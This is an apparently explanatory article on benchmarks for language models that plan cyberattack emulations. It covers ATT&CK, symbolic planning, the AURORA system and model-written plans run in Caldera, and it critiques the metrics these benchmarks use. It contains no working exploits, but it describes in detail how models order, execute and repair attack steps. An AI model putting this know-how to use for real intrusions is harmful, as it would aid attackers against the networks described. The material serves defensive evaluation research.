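# How well language models plan realistic cyberattacks, and how emulation benchmarks should measure it

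## What attack emulation is and what a planning test asks of a model

Attack emulation reproduces the known behaviour of real attackers on a test network to check its defences. For example, a bank's staff can read how a criminal group broke into other banks, repeat the group's steps on a copy of their own systems, and check which steps their monitoring software detected. Researchers now ask whether a general language model such as GPT or Claude could plan and carry out such an attack itself. Such a model would make these exercises far cheaper for defenders, but the same ability would also be useful to attackers.

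### Why defenders attack their own networks

Most organisations already scan their machines for known weaknesses, and many pay for penetration tests. *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025), which describes an emulation program of the same name, notes that both methods usually cover a narrow set of systems and concentrate on finding and exploiting weaknesses. Attack emulation follows the whole course of an attack, so it also shows whether anybody notices the intruder and reacts. It can give trainees a realistic opponent, and it lets researchers test several security products against the same attack.

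The stage after the break-in deserves this attention because attackers spend a long time in it. Missotten, Rimmer and colleagues cite a global median of 11 days between an intruder's arrival and detection in 2024 in *On the Potential of LLMs for Offensive Security*. They also cite a 2016 estimate that attackers spend about 80% of their time moving from machine to machine, but that figure is old enough to treat as only a rough guide.

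Penetration testing has a different aim from emulation. The *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes testers who imitate real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. An emulation team already has an account of what the attacker did and wants to know how the defences respond. In *From Sands to Mansions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add that penetration testers explore a system they know partly or not at all, whereas emulation takes place in a known environment.

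The second difference is less reliable than the first. Under another definition in the NIST glossary, testers use all available documentation, including source code. And Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues call their program an emulator although it starts with no knowledge of its target. Known behaviour is what distinguishes emulation. Each test designer chooses how much the attacking side knows about the network, and that choice matters a great deal for language models.

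### ATT&CK, threat reports and attack chains

To repeat an attacker's behaviour, people need a vocabulary for it. Most use ATT&CK, a public catalogue from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes how the catalogue grew out of exercises on a live part of MITRE's own corporate network, where one team emulated attackers, another tried to detect them, and both needed the same names for the same behaviour.

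The catalogue groups attack techniques under tactics. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* page defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique as the "how", such as copying them from where the operating system stores them. A procedure is the particular way one attacker carried out a technique. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) page lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques in the October 2026 version for company networks.

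MITRE takes most of this from threat reports, which are published accounts of how a real attacker or group behaved. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* page notes that many of these reports analyze malicious software or explain the first break-in, but few describe how attackers link one technique to the next. When MITRE's staff wrote sample plans from such reports, they used their own experience of attacking networks to fill in a possible order. A language model that turns a threat report into a plan also has to fill in the order, and the report often doesn't contain enough information to check whether that order is correct.

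ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and a single intrusion may not include all of them. Strom and colleagues also warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. So a plan that names techniques from a dozen tactics shows only breadth.

A plan has to produce an attack chain, a series of steps in which later steps depend on what earlier ones achieved. Wang and colleagues explain why defenders need whole chains. Compressing files is ordinary office behaviour, but it becomes suspicious when somebody has just gathered those files from around the network and then sends the archive outside. A defence that works by connecting such events has to be tested on the whole sequence.

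The older tools only partly meet this need. Atomic Red Team is a library of small tests that each imitate one technique. Red Canary, the security firm behind the library, says on its *Atomic Red Team* (2024) page that the main purpose is to check whether monitoring systems record the behaviour at all. The tests are designed to depend little on one another, so they are easy to run but unsuitable for chaining together. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues report that the library covers 14 of the 15 tactics but has no planning component.

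Caldera, MITRE's own emulation platform, runs steps in sequence. A central server sends instructions to small programs on the test machines, and a user picks the available actions and the rule for choosing among them. Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis (2022), in *CALDERA*, explain that many of these actions have requirements and that the software uses information gathered during an operation. It is therefore a little unfair to describe Caldera as a player of scripted sequences, as people often do, or to class it with tools that run actions one after another without modelling how they depend on each other, as Wang and colleagues do. Early versions even planned towards a goal, but the library of actions grew faster than anyone could write the formal descriptions that such planning needs. The planners that came with the 2022 version worked through the actions by fixed priority or in stages. A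 newer planner, described by Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues, chooses actions by their expected future rewards.

### A plan for getting into a locked room

The missing formal descriptions are lists of preconditions and effects. A precondition is something that must be true before an action can happen, and an effect is what the action changes. A house with three rooms can illustrate both. A person is in the hall, which has a locked door to the study. The key is in the kitchen, and the person's goal is to be holding a book that is in the study.

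| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the kitchen | In the hall | In the kitchen, no longer in the hall |
| Take the key | In the kitchen, key is there | Holding the key |
| Walk back to the hall | In the kitchen | In the hall, no longer in the kitchen |
| Unlock the study | In the hall, holding the key | Study unlocked |
| Enter the study | In the hall, study unlocked | In the study, no longer in the hall |
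| Take the book | In the study, book is there | Holding the book |

Planning researchers write such a problem as four items, (P, A, I, G). P is the set of all facts that could be true or false, A is the set of actions, I is the starting state and G is the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to G. To check a plan, a program starts with the facts in I, confirms that they include the first action's preconditions, updates them with the action's effects, and moves on to the next action. If every action's preconditions are met and the facts in G hold at the end, the plan works. A symbolic planner is a program that searches for a sequence that passes this check.

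The list "go to the kitchen, take the key, unlock the study, take the book" is not a plan, even though every step is sensible and the order is right. It leaves out walking from the kitchen to the study door and then entering the study. A human reader fills in these moves without noticing, but a machine that executes the list stops at step three because it is still in the kitchen, where there is no study door to unlock.

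A list of actions can also fail by including steps that would run but contribute nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore include an action in a chain only if its preconditions hold and its effects either help a later action or achieve part of the goal. In their example of a step that fails the second condition, an emulated attacker gains higher privileges on a machine just to open the calculator.

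Whether a plan passes depends partly on how strictly the rules describe the world. Miller, Alford and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Adversary Emulation*, use rules under which actions only add facts. Under such rules, a person who has stood in the hall counts as being there for good, so the plan can leave out the walk back. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, reports that security models commonly make this assumption, and defends it on the grounds that an attacker who has obtained a password does not usually lose it, short of being caught. The assumption is reasonable for passwords, but it is a poor fit when defenders can take back what the attacker has gained.

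### Four abilities that tests tend to mix

An attack takes four abilities: knowing techniques, ordering them into a plan, carrying the plan out, and revising it after a failure. Getting a book that is locked away takes the same four. A person has to know that keys open locks, put the steps in a workable order, carry them out even if the lock is stiff, and change the plan if the key is not in the kitchen.

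Knowledge is the easiest thing to test on its own. Missotten and colleagues describe question-and-answer benchmarks for security, including one that takes all its multiple-choice questions from a single textbook. A high score shows that a model can recall facts about security, or possibly that its training data included the questions, since many of these benchmarks are public.

Ordering can also be tested alone, and results have improved quickly since several influential studies concluded that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly generated problems from eight families of puzzle, such as stacking blocks and delivering parcels, none of them related to security. Each model received the complete rules in formal notation and had no tools,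 and a separate program checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems. The best of three conventional planners solved 234 with half an hour per problem, GPT-5 solved 205, and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none.

The lead did not hold in every family of puzzles. In one about planetary rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems, while the best overall planner solved 31. The models also needed far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core.

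Corrêa and colleagues also ran a version of the test with every meaningful name in the rules replaced by a random string, which helps show whether the models were ordering steps or just recalling familiar puzzles. The change makes no difference to a symbolic planner. GPT-5's score fell from 205 to 152, so it had relied a fair amount on the names, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only to 231. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it had often recognised four of the eight puzzle families by their structure alone, but it lost only seven problems in total across the other four.

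So the old claim that language models cannot plan no longer holds for problems with complete written rules. This is a major restriction, because somebody had already worked out every precondition and effect for the models, a job that became too large for Caldera's developers. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues judge that attack systems built on language models struggle to model these preconditions and effects and plan with them. The systems they reviewed mostly use earlier models, so the judgement may be out of date on how well models order actions. The puzzle results do not show whether a model can work out the preconditions and effects itself from untidy documentation.

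A test can measure execution and revision only if the model acts on a system that responds. Missotten and colleagues call such tests task-based and describe a typical difficulty, where a model finds a password early and must remember it and recognize its use many steps later. A model can fail at this even with an excellent grasp of techniques and a sound first plan. If the test records only whether the model reached the final goal, nobody can tell which ability was lacking.

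### Telling the model about the network, or making it look

All of this assumed that the person already knew the layout of the house. A test designer can likewise give a model a description of the network, including the machines, their software and the connections between them, or can require the model to discover these itself.

Miller and colleagues, who worked on Caldera, argue that the main difficulty for an attacker is not knowing what the network contains. They call uncertainty bounded when the possibilities are known in advance, so that a plan can include a branch for each one. An attacker who collects the passwords stored on a machine faces a harder kind of uncertainty, because the passwords may belong to accounts the attacker didn't know existed and so couldn't have planned for.

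In this notation, the attacker at time *i* is aware of only F<sub>i</sub>, a subset of the full set of facts P. The attacker knows that each fact in F<sub>i</sub> could be true or false, but may not know which are true. Discovery actions add facts to F<sub>i</sub>. The attacker therefore usually can't plan the whole attack in advance, and must instead choose the best next action, see what happens and choose again. Planning continues throughout the attack, and the attacker revises the plan routinely, not only after bad luck.

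Wang and colleagues, by contrast, leave planning under incomplete information out of their work. This is reasonable for a defender, who owns the network and can list most of what is on it with ordinary inventory software. Hoffmann's survey also shows how quickly planning becomes harder to compute when information is incomplete. At one extreme, models assume a fully known network, and a commercial testing tool has used such models since 2010, after scanning the network first. At the other, models assign probabilities to everything the attacker does not know. In experiments by Hoffmann and co-workers, these became infeasible to solve directly for more than one machine.

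However, giving a language model full information about the environment does much of an attacker's work for it, which makes it harder to judge what the model could do in an attacker's hands. Missotten and colleagues hold that a realistic evaluation assumes no prior knowledge of the environment, though they concede that results then vary widely from run to run. Some professional tests also start this way. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes a test of a critical infrastructure organisation in which the attacking team began without knowing what technology the organisation had. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* page describes tests that give the tester partial information, such as an ordinary user's account. Readers need to know which of these starting points a model had in order to interpret its success rate.

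### Where evidence about language models comes from

Researchers have studied the question in four ways, each of which tests a different part of it. Some judge the plans themselves in a known environment, as the AURORA experiment did when it compared a symbolic planner with general models. This approach comes closest to isolating a model's knowledge of attack steps and its ability to order them, but it does not test discovery.

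Other tests have models attack test networks, such as cyber ranges, which are isolated simulated networks. A model then needs all four abilities at once and usually has to explore the network. The results depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and on how closely the network resembles a real one. Comparisons with human testers help readers interpret the results, because they can't tell from a raw score on an invented network whether a professional would have found it easy.

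Records of real misuse are the only evidence from networks not built for testing. MITRE's October 2026 update to ATT&CK added an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Such a case shows that AI played a part in a real intrusion, but it is harder to tell how much of the planning the people involved did themselves. Failed attempts also seldom leave a public record.

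## The AURORA experiment, which set a symbolic planner against general models

When Corrêa and colleagues tested language models on planning puzzles, they gave each model a complete set of written rules. Real attack tools have no such rules, only documentation of very uneven quality, and someone has to work out from it what each action requires and what it changes. AURORA, an emulation system by Wang and colleagues, uses a language model for this step and a symbolic planner for the planning.

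In April 2025 the developers compared AURORA with four general models and reported a large lead. The general models only described the actions, and the rest of AURORA's pipeline built the chains. The result therefore mostly reflects how well the models wrote the descriptions, and it doesn't show that they are bad at planning attacks.

### How AURORA builds an attack chain

AURORA starts from attack actions that others have published. The first version, from July 2024, took them from a widely used penetration-testing tool, a catalogue of ordinary Windows programs that attackers misuse, and Atomic Red Team. A language model reads the documentation for each action and labels the action's preconditions and effects.

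In a draft between the July 2024 and April 2025 versions, Wang and colleagues describe guiding the model with separate questions about what will run the action, whether it needs elevated privileges, which files must be in place, and what passwords or other information the attacker must already have. They also tried asking the model for every precondition. For an action that copies a file onto another machine, the model answered this open question with seven preconditions, including enough disk space and avoiding detection. With the guided questions, it listed two.

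The extra preconditions are mostly true, but they can ruin a plan. If an action requires "enough disk space", the planner will never use it unless somebody adds that condition to the starting state, because attack tools don't have it as an effect.

A planner also compares labels without understanding them. In the locked study example, if one action's effect is "holding the key" and another's precondition is "has the study key", the planner treats these as unrelated facts and the door stays locked. So the labels have to match exactly across thousands of actions, which come from tools whose developers never coordinated their terms.

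The intermediate draft dealt with this problem after the model had written its preconditions and effects as free English sentences. A clustering program grouped sentences with similar meanings, and the model then wrote one label for each group. The grouping missed some connections, so the model also judged whether one label implied another, as when an attacker who can run any program can also run a particular one. This process produced more than 900 labels for more than 1,800 actions. Wang and colleagues argued at the time that a comprehensive standard set of preconditions and effects was not feasible, because attacks involve everything from hardware to applications.

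By April 2025 they had changed the design to give the model a vocabulary in advance. It has categories for the environment, the program that runs an action, the payload (the attacker's own code), processes, files, users, passwords, information and data, plus a few miscellaneous labels. Many entries are templates with a blank to fill in, such as the name of a piece of software on the target machine. The model can add a label when none on the list fits, but it starts from a common list that human experts supplied.

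The planner receives the labelled actions, a starting state and a goal, such as deleting a certain file. Most planners stop at the first plan they find. To get more, AURORA raises the penalty on the actions in each plan it finds, then searches again for the plan with the lowest total penalty. This pushes the planner towards actions it has not used yet. The search ends after several rounds without a new plan, or at a preset number.

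AURORA also has to make the chain resemble a particular attacker's behaviour, so a language model extracts a list of ATT&CK techniques from a threat report. In the intermediate draft, every action had a default cost of 100. If the action's technique appeared in the report, the cost fell to 10 × *s*, where *s* measures the distance in meaning between the action's description and the matching passage. A close match therefore had a cost near zero. The planner could still choose an unreported action when it had no other way to reach the goal, which matters because threat reports leave out many steps.

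The April 2025 version has the planner maximise a total reward instead. This can favour longer chains, because any extra action that earns a reward improves the chain, whereas an extra action can never improve a chain scored by cost.

The quality of the list of techniques limits how well the steering works. In the July 2024 version, the model found on average about 80% of the techniques that CISA had listed in the appendices of ten reports. It relied too much on keywords. In one report, for example, it mistook criminals contacting their victims to demand a ransom for the hidden channel through which attackers control infected machines. Some of its apparent errors were real techniques that CISA had missed.

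At the end, people still fill in details such as file locations, and a few steps need someone to click through an on-screen window.

### What the April 2025 comparison measured

The four general models, all from 2024, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Meta's Llama 3.3, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Each wrote its own labels for the actions, and the pipeline then searched for chains as usual.

Wang and colleagues report that AURORA produced 247 working chains, about twice as many as o1. Its chains averaged 4.98 actions, compared with about two for the general models. 79% of AURORA's chains were correct, about three times the share for the best general model.

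The number of chains shows how many different routes the planner can find through a set of labelled actions. It reveals little about any single chain and depends partly on when the search stops. Average length is the mean number of actions per chain. Correctness, the share of a system's chains that are valid, is the most informative of these figures because a system could raise the other two by linking actions that don't belong together.

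A symbolic planner only returns chains that satisfy the labels it receives, so when a chain is wrong, the fault is almost certainly in a label. Labels can be wrong in four ways, and the house example shows how each one affects the plan.

| Mistake in the labels | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Unlocking the study doesn't require the key | The planner returns a chain that fails |
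| False effect | Walking to the kitchen also puts the key in the person's hand | The planner returns a chain that fails |
| Unneeded precondition | Taking the book requires good lighting | The planner misses a chain that would work |
| Missing effect | Taking the key doesn't count as holding it | The planner misses a chain that would work |

The mistakes in the top two rows lower correctness. Those in the bottom two lead to fewer and shorter chains, as do labels that mean the same thing but are worded differently. The general models did worse on all three measures, so their labels were probably too lax in some places and too strict or inconsistent in others.

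A moderate difference in how often labels match could produce the whole gap in chain length, even with no difference in planning ability. Suppose that each time a chain could continue, there is a fixed probability *q* that the labels match and the planner can add another action. Chains then have 1/(1 − *q*) actions on average, which is two when *q* is 50% and five when *q* is 80%. Real chains don't follow this formula exactly, because the planner can choose among many routes.

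AURORA contains a language model, and the general models could use AURORA's pipeline, including its running list of labels, so the experiment did not compare a planner alone with language models alone. The difference was that the general models lacked the prepared vocabulary. The comparison therefore shows that 2024 models write much better formal descriptions of attack actions when experts have first decided what kinds of facts to describe.

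The comparison is still useful because it suggests that the models of 2024 could not reliably work out preconditions and effects from untidy documentation without help, a question the puzzle tests had left open. AURORA's developers wrote only the framework by hand and had a model fill in the descriptions, which had become too much work for Caldera's developers.

### Earlier evidence that points the same way

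The July 2024 version contains a comparison with a similar confound. Wang and colleagues asked plain GPT-4o to write configuration files for the virtual machines on which an emulated attack would run. The syntax was correct in 21 of 22 files, but none produced working machines, while AURORA succeeded on all 22. In most of GPT-4o's failures, the model had chosen a machine image that the required software did not support, and in some the image did not exist.

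AURORA also used a language model for this, but its prompts contained verified example files that the model only had to adapt. Wang and colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on language models alone for security questions. This was reasonable advice in mid-2024, but GPT-4o would probably have done far better if given the same examples.

Another test in that version more cleanly isolates the value of linking steps. Wang and colleagues took the 163 steps from 22 threat reports that AURORA could place in a plan, and ran them with and without accounting for dependencies between them. Accounting for dependencies raised the number of steps that worked from 79 (48%) to 125 (77%). AURORA had to add 65 steps that the reports never mentioned, and only one report needed no additions.

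None of these experiments had a general model plan an attack from labelled actions. A direct test of planning would give the symbolic planner and each general model the same labelled actions, starting state and goal, then count the valid attack chains each produces. Corrêa and colleagues did this for puzzles, and the best recent model slightly outscored the best planner. Current models might well outscore the planner on a small set of attack actions too. The result is harder to guess for a library of thousands of actions, which is a much larger input than any of those puzzles.

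Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the AURORA comparison with 2026 models. Planning scores rose so much between GPT-3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that AURORA's lead over the 2024 models is a poor guide to its lead over current ones. AURORA's vocabulary may still help, since even a very capable model has to choose among several wordings that mean the same thing. But a current model could plausibly invent its own vocabulary and use it consistently, which would remove most of AURORA's advantage.

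### Whether a longer chain is a better chain

The comparison treats AURORA's longer chains as a strength. Defenders have good reason to agree, because a chain of two actions hardly tests a defence that works by connecting events. Longer chains are also harder to get right, since each added action is another chance for a mistake. AURORA's chains were both longer and more often correct than the general models' chains, which is more impressive than either result alone.

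The preference for longer plans makes much less sense for an attacker. An intruder who can reach the goal in three steps has no reason to take ten, and each extra step gives defenders another chance to notice. Conventional planners usually look for the plan that needs the fewest steps or resources, for similar reasons. If a model with good labels found a valid two-step route to the same goal, ranking plans by length would penalize the model for it.

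Chain length also depends on how finely the library divides an attack into actions. One library may list "install the control program" as a single action, while another lists preparing, copying and starting the program as three, which makes its chains longer for the same attack. Lengths can therefore be compared fairly only between systems that use the same library. The April 2025 comparison mostly meets this condition, but comparisons with hand-written emulation plans would not.

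There is some evidence that much of AURORA's chaining consists of this kind of preparation. *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (Varunsegar, 2026) cites a figure from the AURORA paper on causal connections, in which an effect of one action satisfies a precondition of a later one. Labels about payloads and about the programs that run actions account for 70.1% of these connections. An attack fails without such links, but they are mostly about getting the attacker's tools onto a machine and running. The remaining 30% contains most of the links in which an attacker learns something on one machine and uses it on another. Those links are closer to what people mean by planning an intrusion.

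AURORA requires every action to serve a later one or the goal, which gives some protection against padding. The rule still allows detours, such as a roundabout way of obtaining a password. A better way to use length would be to check whether each chain is about as long, and as varied, as the real intrusion described in the threat report behind it.

### What changed in the 2026 version

The version of the paper accepted for ACNS 2026, a conference on cryptography and network security, differs so much from earlier versions that readers should check which one a citation refers to.

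| Version | How the labels arise | Main figures |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | A model fills in a structured entry for each action and links the entries | 125 of 163 steps worked, against 79 without linking |
| Intermediate draft | A model writes free sentences, which software groups into labels | More than 1,800 actions and 900 labels |
| April 2025 | A model uses a prepared vocabulary and can add to it | 4.98 actions per chain in the comparison; 79% of chains correct; 1,056 chains in all |
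| ACNS 2026 | A model uses a vocabulary with nine categories | 250 chains with 55.2 steps on average; 93% of preconditions and 86% of effects correct |

The 2026 version has fewer chains, but they are far longer. The rise from about 5 actions to about 55 steps does not show a tenfold improvement in planning. The April 2025 figure comes from a search for as many different chains as possible, which turns up many short ones. The library has also grown to more than 5,500 actions, giving the planner more to choose from. And a planner rewarded for matching a report tends to build long chains when the report describes many techniques.

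The 2026 version no longer includes general models among its main baselines, so it adds little about how they compare with a specialised system. AURORA's evidence on that question still rests on the four models from April 2025.

The 2026 version is more informative about labels, though, because Wang and colleagues checked them directly. The model got 93% of preconditions and 86% of effects right. Without the guiding prompts, labels were wrong for 58% of actions. This drop in accuracy without the prompts is the strongest support for the view that AURORA's advantage comes from its framework.

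In the 2026 figures, effects proved harder for the model than preconditions. Wang and colleagues had explained in the intermediate draft that they left the model unguided on effects because developers are keen to advertise what their tools do, while documentation often leaves out preconditions. Effects may have been harder because documentation describes a tool's purpose in general terms, while a planner needs an exact account of what the tool has changed on the machine.

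Even at 86% accuracy, a chain of 55 steps would contain about eight wrong effects if each step had one effect and errors were spread evenly. Some would be harmless because nothing later in the chain depends on them. But two kinds of error may be more common in chains than in the library as a whole, because the planner searches for easy routes. A missing precondition makes an action look easier than it is, and a false effect makes an action look more useful than it is.

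*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a test of AURORA's published chains for ten threat reports, run in the Windows environment that AURORA's developers supply. The chains averaged 24.7 steps, less than half the average in the 2026 paper, and 60.7% of the steps worked, leaving about ten failed steps per chain. In July 2024, Wang and colleagues had reported that 66 of 91 steps (73%) worked for the same ten reports, but they used different chains and did not count the steps that AURORA had added. A correctly labeled step can still fail because of a badly chosen setting or a missing program. Even so, the results show that a plan can be valid for AURORA and contain many steps that fail when run.

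### Chains that pass every check and still fail

Varunsegar shows in detail how a valid plan can go wrong. The study is small, with one author, and covers 16 Atomic Red Team techniques on a single Windows machine with antivirus software running. A language model (GPT-4.1 for most of the techniques) proposed labels from each test's description and a record of its run. A person then checked the labels, and a symbolic planner did the planning.

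Of 808 labels, 89 (11%) needed correction. This is in the same range as the error rates in AURORA's 2026 version, although the model here had the advantage of seeing each test's outcome as well as the documentation. The model seemed to make more mistakes when a test succeeded at first but failed at a later stage, but Varunsegar has only one worked example of this. For two techniques, the documentation wrongly stated that the test needed no elevated privileges, and the test failed without them. A system that reads only documentation would copy that error into its labels.

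One technique lets an attacker run commands on another machine over the network, and it seems to require only an account with administrator rights there. Varunsegar's attempt with such an account failed, but the identical attempt succeeded after a change to one Windows security setting. If the planner's vocabulary had a single label for having administrator rights and being able to use them over the network, the planner would include a step that fails on any machine with the default setting. The attack chain would still pass every automatic check, because the checks use the same labels.

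This kind of check confirms only that a plan is consistent with its own description of the world. The share of attack chains counted as "correct" in a comparison is therefore much more meaningful when someone has run the chains, or at least compared them with how the systems really behave.

Tests of single techniques show what each technique needs and produces, but real attackers also order their steps for reasons that aren't preconditions, such as habit, caution or convenience. Varunsegar built a four-step chain and found no evidence that the second step needed the first, since each worked by itself. To get the intended order, Varunsegar had to add a precondition that the tests did not support. AURORA draws on the same kind of single-technique material. Its reward can favour the techniques in a threat report, but this does not ensure that they appear in the right order.

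Varunsegar mainly asked whether AURORA needs nine categories of labels. With either five or nine categories, the planner found a plan for the same 13 of the 16 techniques and no solution for the other three. However, the nine-category version had the same labels under different headings, and the planner ignores headings, so the outcomes could not have differed and the comparison doesn't settle the question. The finer categories drew a useful distinction for only one technique. The case of the administrator rights suggests that testing the labels on a real machine matters more than the number of categories.

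Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues have a more basic objection to the design. AURORA finishes its plan before the attack begins, so it cannot adapt to what it finds. They argue that this kind of planning is unsuitable for emulation, which always involves both planning and acting. The objection is fair when AURORA's results are used as evidence about attackers, who have to discover the network as they go. But a fixed plan is an advantage for a defender who knows the network and wants to repeat the same attack against several security products, so the objection is too broad.

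They also complain that the paper does not clearly describe how AURORA makes its results reproducible or controls the variety of its chains. The April 2025 appendix partly answers the point about variety by explaining how the search moves away from actions it has already used. As for reproducibility, the same labels, costs and goal will generally give the same plan, but a language model writes the labels and may word them differently another time. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment therefore needs the developers' labelled actions as well as their method.

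## Emulation plans that language models write from threat reports

AURORA plans with a symbolic planner and uses a language model only to describe actions and read the threat report. A language model can also write the whole plan, run it and correct the steps that fail. Jueon Choi and colleagues built and tested such a system in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (July 2026). The best model's plans covered about half of the techniques in the threat reports, and most of the planned steps ran. It is much less clear how many of those steps achieved what the real attackers had achieved.

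### From an incident report to a running plan

Choi and colleagues used 11 reports that South Korea's internet security agency published between 2020 and 2024. The reports are unusually good material because they average about 42 pages, list the attackers' techniques under ATT&CK's tactics, and include details such as file locations and the commands the attackers typed. The 250 reports used for AURORA's 2026 chains are less than a fifth as long on average.

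Before the model starts, a person writes a description of the test network's machines, software and user accounts, so the model plans in a known environment, as with AURORA. The model reads the report in pieces and lists the attackers' goals, leaving out addresses and passwords that belonged to the original victim. It then uses the list and the network description to write one or more steps for each goal, labels each step with an ATT&CK technique and notes which steps depend on others. Caldera runs the plan on a network of up to three machines.

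When a step fails, a program sorts the error message into one of four types: a badly written command, a missing prerequisite such as access rights, something absent from the network, or a timeout. The model uses the error message, its type and any earlier attempts to rewrite the command, in up to three rounds of repair.

Choi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast five times each on every report. All four models are now at least a year old, so current models would probably do better.

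### Precision, recall and F1

The researchers measured how much of a threat report a plan reproduces by comparing the techniques in each. For example, a plan might use 6 techniques, 4 of which are among the 10 that the report describes.

- Precision is the share of the plan's techniques that are in the report: 4/6, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of the report's techniques that are in the plan: 4/10, or 40%.
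- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 50%.

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A plan with a single technique, correctly taken from the report, would have 100% precision and 10% recall. The ordinary average of the two is 55%, but F1 is only 18%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best F1, at 60.50%, with 73.95% precision and 52.48% recall. About a quarter of the techniques in its plans were not in the threat reports, and it left out nearly half of the techniques the reports contained. GPT-4o had slightly higher precision, at 77.51%, but its plans were shorter and left out more of the reported techniques.

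Recall can understate how much of a report a plan covers. For one report on targeted phishing, the plan and the report shared 19 techniques, 2 were only in the plan and 35 were only in the report, so precision was 90% and recall 35%. The plan included some of those 35 without labelling them separately. For example, the model created and started a Windows service in one step and didn't label starting the service as its own technique. Choi and colleagues relied on Claude itself to analyse these omissions, which is a weak check, but the explanation is plausible.

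### What the repairs fixed

Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans had 27.3 steps on average. On the first attempt, 69.63% of the steps ran, and this rose to 84.22% after repairs. The share rose by a similar amount for the other models.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a higher final success rate, 87.86%, but its plans averaged only 13.3 steps, so each had about 12 working steps, compared with 23 for Claude. A model can therefore raise its success rate by attempting fewer steps.

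The breakdown of Claude's failures says more about planning than the overall rate does.

| Reason for failure | Failed steps | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Badly written command | 245 | 101 (41%) |
| Missing prerequisite | 117 | 32 (27%) |
| Something absent from the network | 31 | 19 (61%) |
| Timeout | 26 | 4 (15%) |
| Outside these four types | 57 | 0 |

These 156 repairs would raise the success rate by about 10 percentage points, but the reported gain is 14.6. The table is therefore a better guide to which failures are hard to fix than to the exact number of repairs.

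The failures from missing prerequisites are the most relevant to planning. Of these 117 failures, 53 came from a single report, where the model repeated one formatting mistake in login details and could often fix it the same way. In the other ten reports, it repaired only 10 of the 64 failures. So the model was fairly good at correcting how it had written a command, but much worse at supplying something the attack should have obtained earlier.

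The design partly explains this. The repair prompt shows the model one failed step and asks only for a new command, so the model cannot add steps to the plan or reorder them. It can sometimes include a missing preparation in the new command. But when an early step fails for good, the steps that need its result fail too, as happened with one of the reports. These repairs test a narrow kind of revision, whereas a person whose step failed would want to be able to try another way to get the same result.

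### Planning in advance and correcting from feedback

Choi and colleagues compared AURORA's published chains with plans that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the same ten threat reports. They ran both in the same Windows environment.

| Measure | Model-written plans | AURORA's chains |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 29.0 | 24.7 |
| Steps that ran at first | 32.90% | 60.72% |
| Steps that ran after repairs | 65.17% | No repairs |
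| Precision | 27.31% | 28.25% |
| Recall | 34.71% | 23.85% |
| F1 | 30.57% | 26.07% |

The model-written plans did slightly better overall. Their final execution rate was higher on five reports, lower on four and tied on one, and their F1 was higher on six and lower on four. The individual plan lengths are all whole numbers, which suggests one run per report, compared with five in the main experiment. Another run could plausibly reverse either result.

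The gap on the first attempt is much larger. Choi and colleagues attribute it to AURORA's library of actions with commands already known to work, whereas their own system writes every command from scratch. They are probably right, but then the comparison does not isolate the value of a symbolic planner, because a language model choosing from the same library would also avoid many badly written commands.

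The same system had managed about 70% at first on the Korean reports. The researchers suggest the results differ because AURORA's reports are shorter and give the model fewer details. If so, the system succeeded on the Korean reports partly because human analysts had written down what the attackers typed. The network also changed, so report length may not fully explain the gap.

Published accounts disagree about whether AURORA can recover when a step fails. Choi and colleagues say it cannot and moves on to the next step. In the 2026 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues say AURORA removes the failed action from the list of available ones and plans the current stage of the attack again. If no other route exists, it skips that stage and continues.

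The published chains are finished scripts, which would explain why Choi and colleagues saw no recovery. Their test therefore gave one system up to three rounds of repairs and AURORA none. A fairer test would let AURORA replan too, especially since Wang and colleagues report no measurement of how much replanning helps.

The replanning also slightly weakens the objection that AURORA can't adapt once an attack has begun. The planner takes failed actions into account, but it assumes that the actions that ran had the effects it predicted, without checking their actual results.

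On these ten reports, tested actions and advance planning gave a much better start, and feedback closed the gap. Replanning changes which steps are taken to reach a goal, while the repairs change how a single step is written, so a system could sensibly use both.

### Steps that run and achieve nothing

A command that searches an empty folder for passwords can finish without an error, so a measure of execution success counts it the same as a search that finds passwords.

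The experiment's instructions make the problem worse because they let the model write a stand-in, such as a command that only prints a message, when the real action is impossible. A stand-in will nearly always run, and Choi and colleagues do not say how many of the successful steps were stand-ins.

They do report that the plans for all 11 reports achieved the attackers' final goal, which was usually to steal data. They count a goal as achieved if the plan contained a step with the goal's label and that step ran. This is weak evidence of theft, because the step could run without the right data, or any data, leaving the network.

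Wang and colleagues used a stricter standard in 2026. They checked whether the collected data reached the attacker to confirm theft, and whether something ran on a second machine to confirm movement through the network. They found a misleading label even in one of MITRE's expert-written plans, where a step listed as gaining higher privileges only copied stored password data, which an attacker would still have to decode and use.

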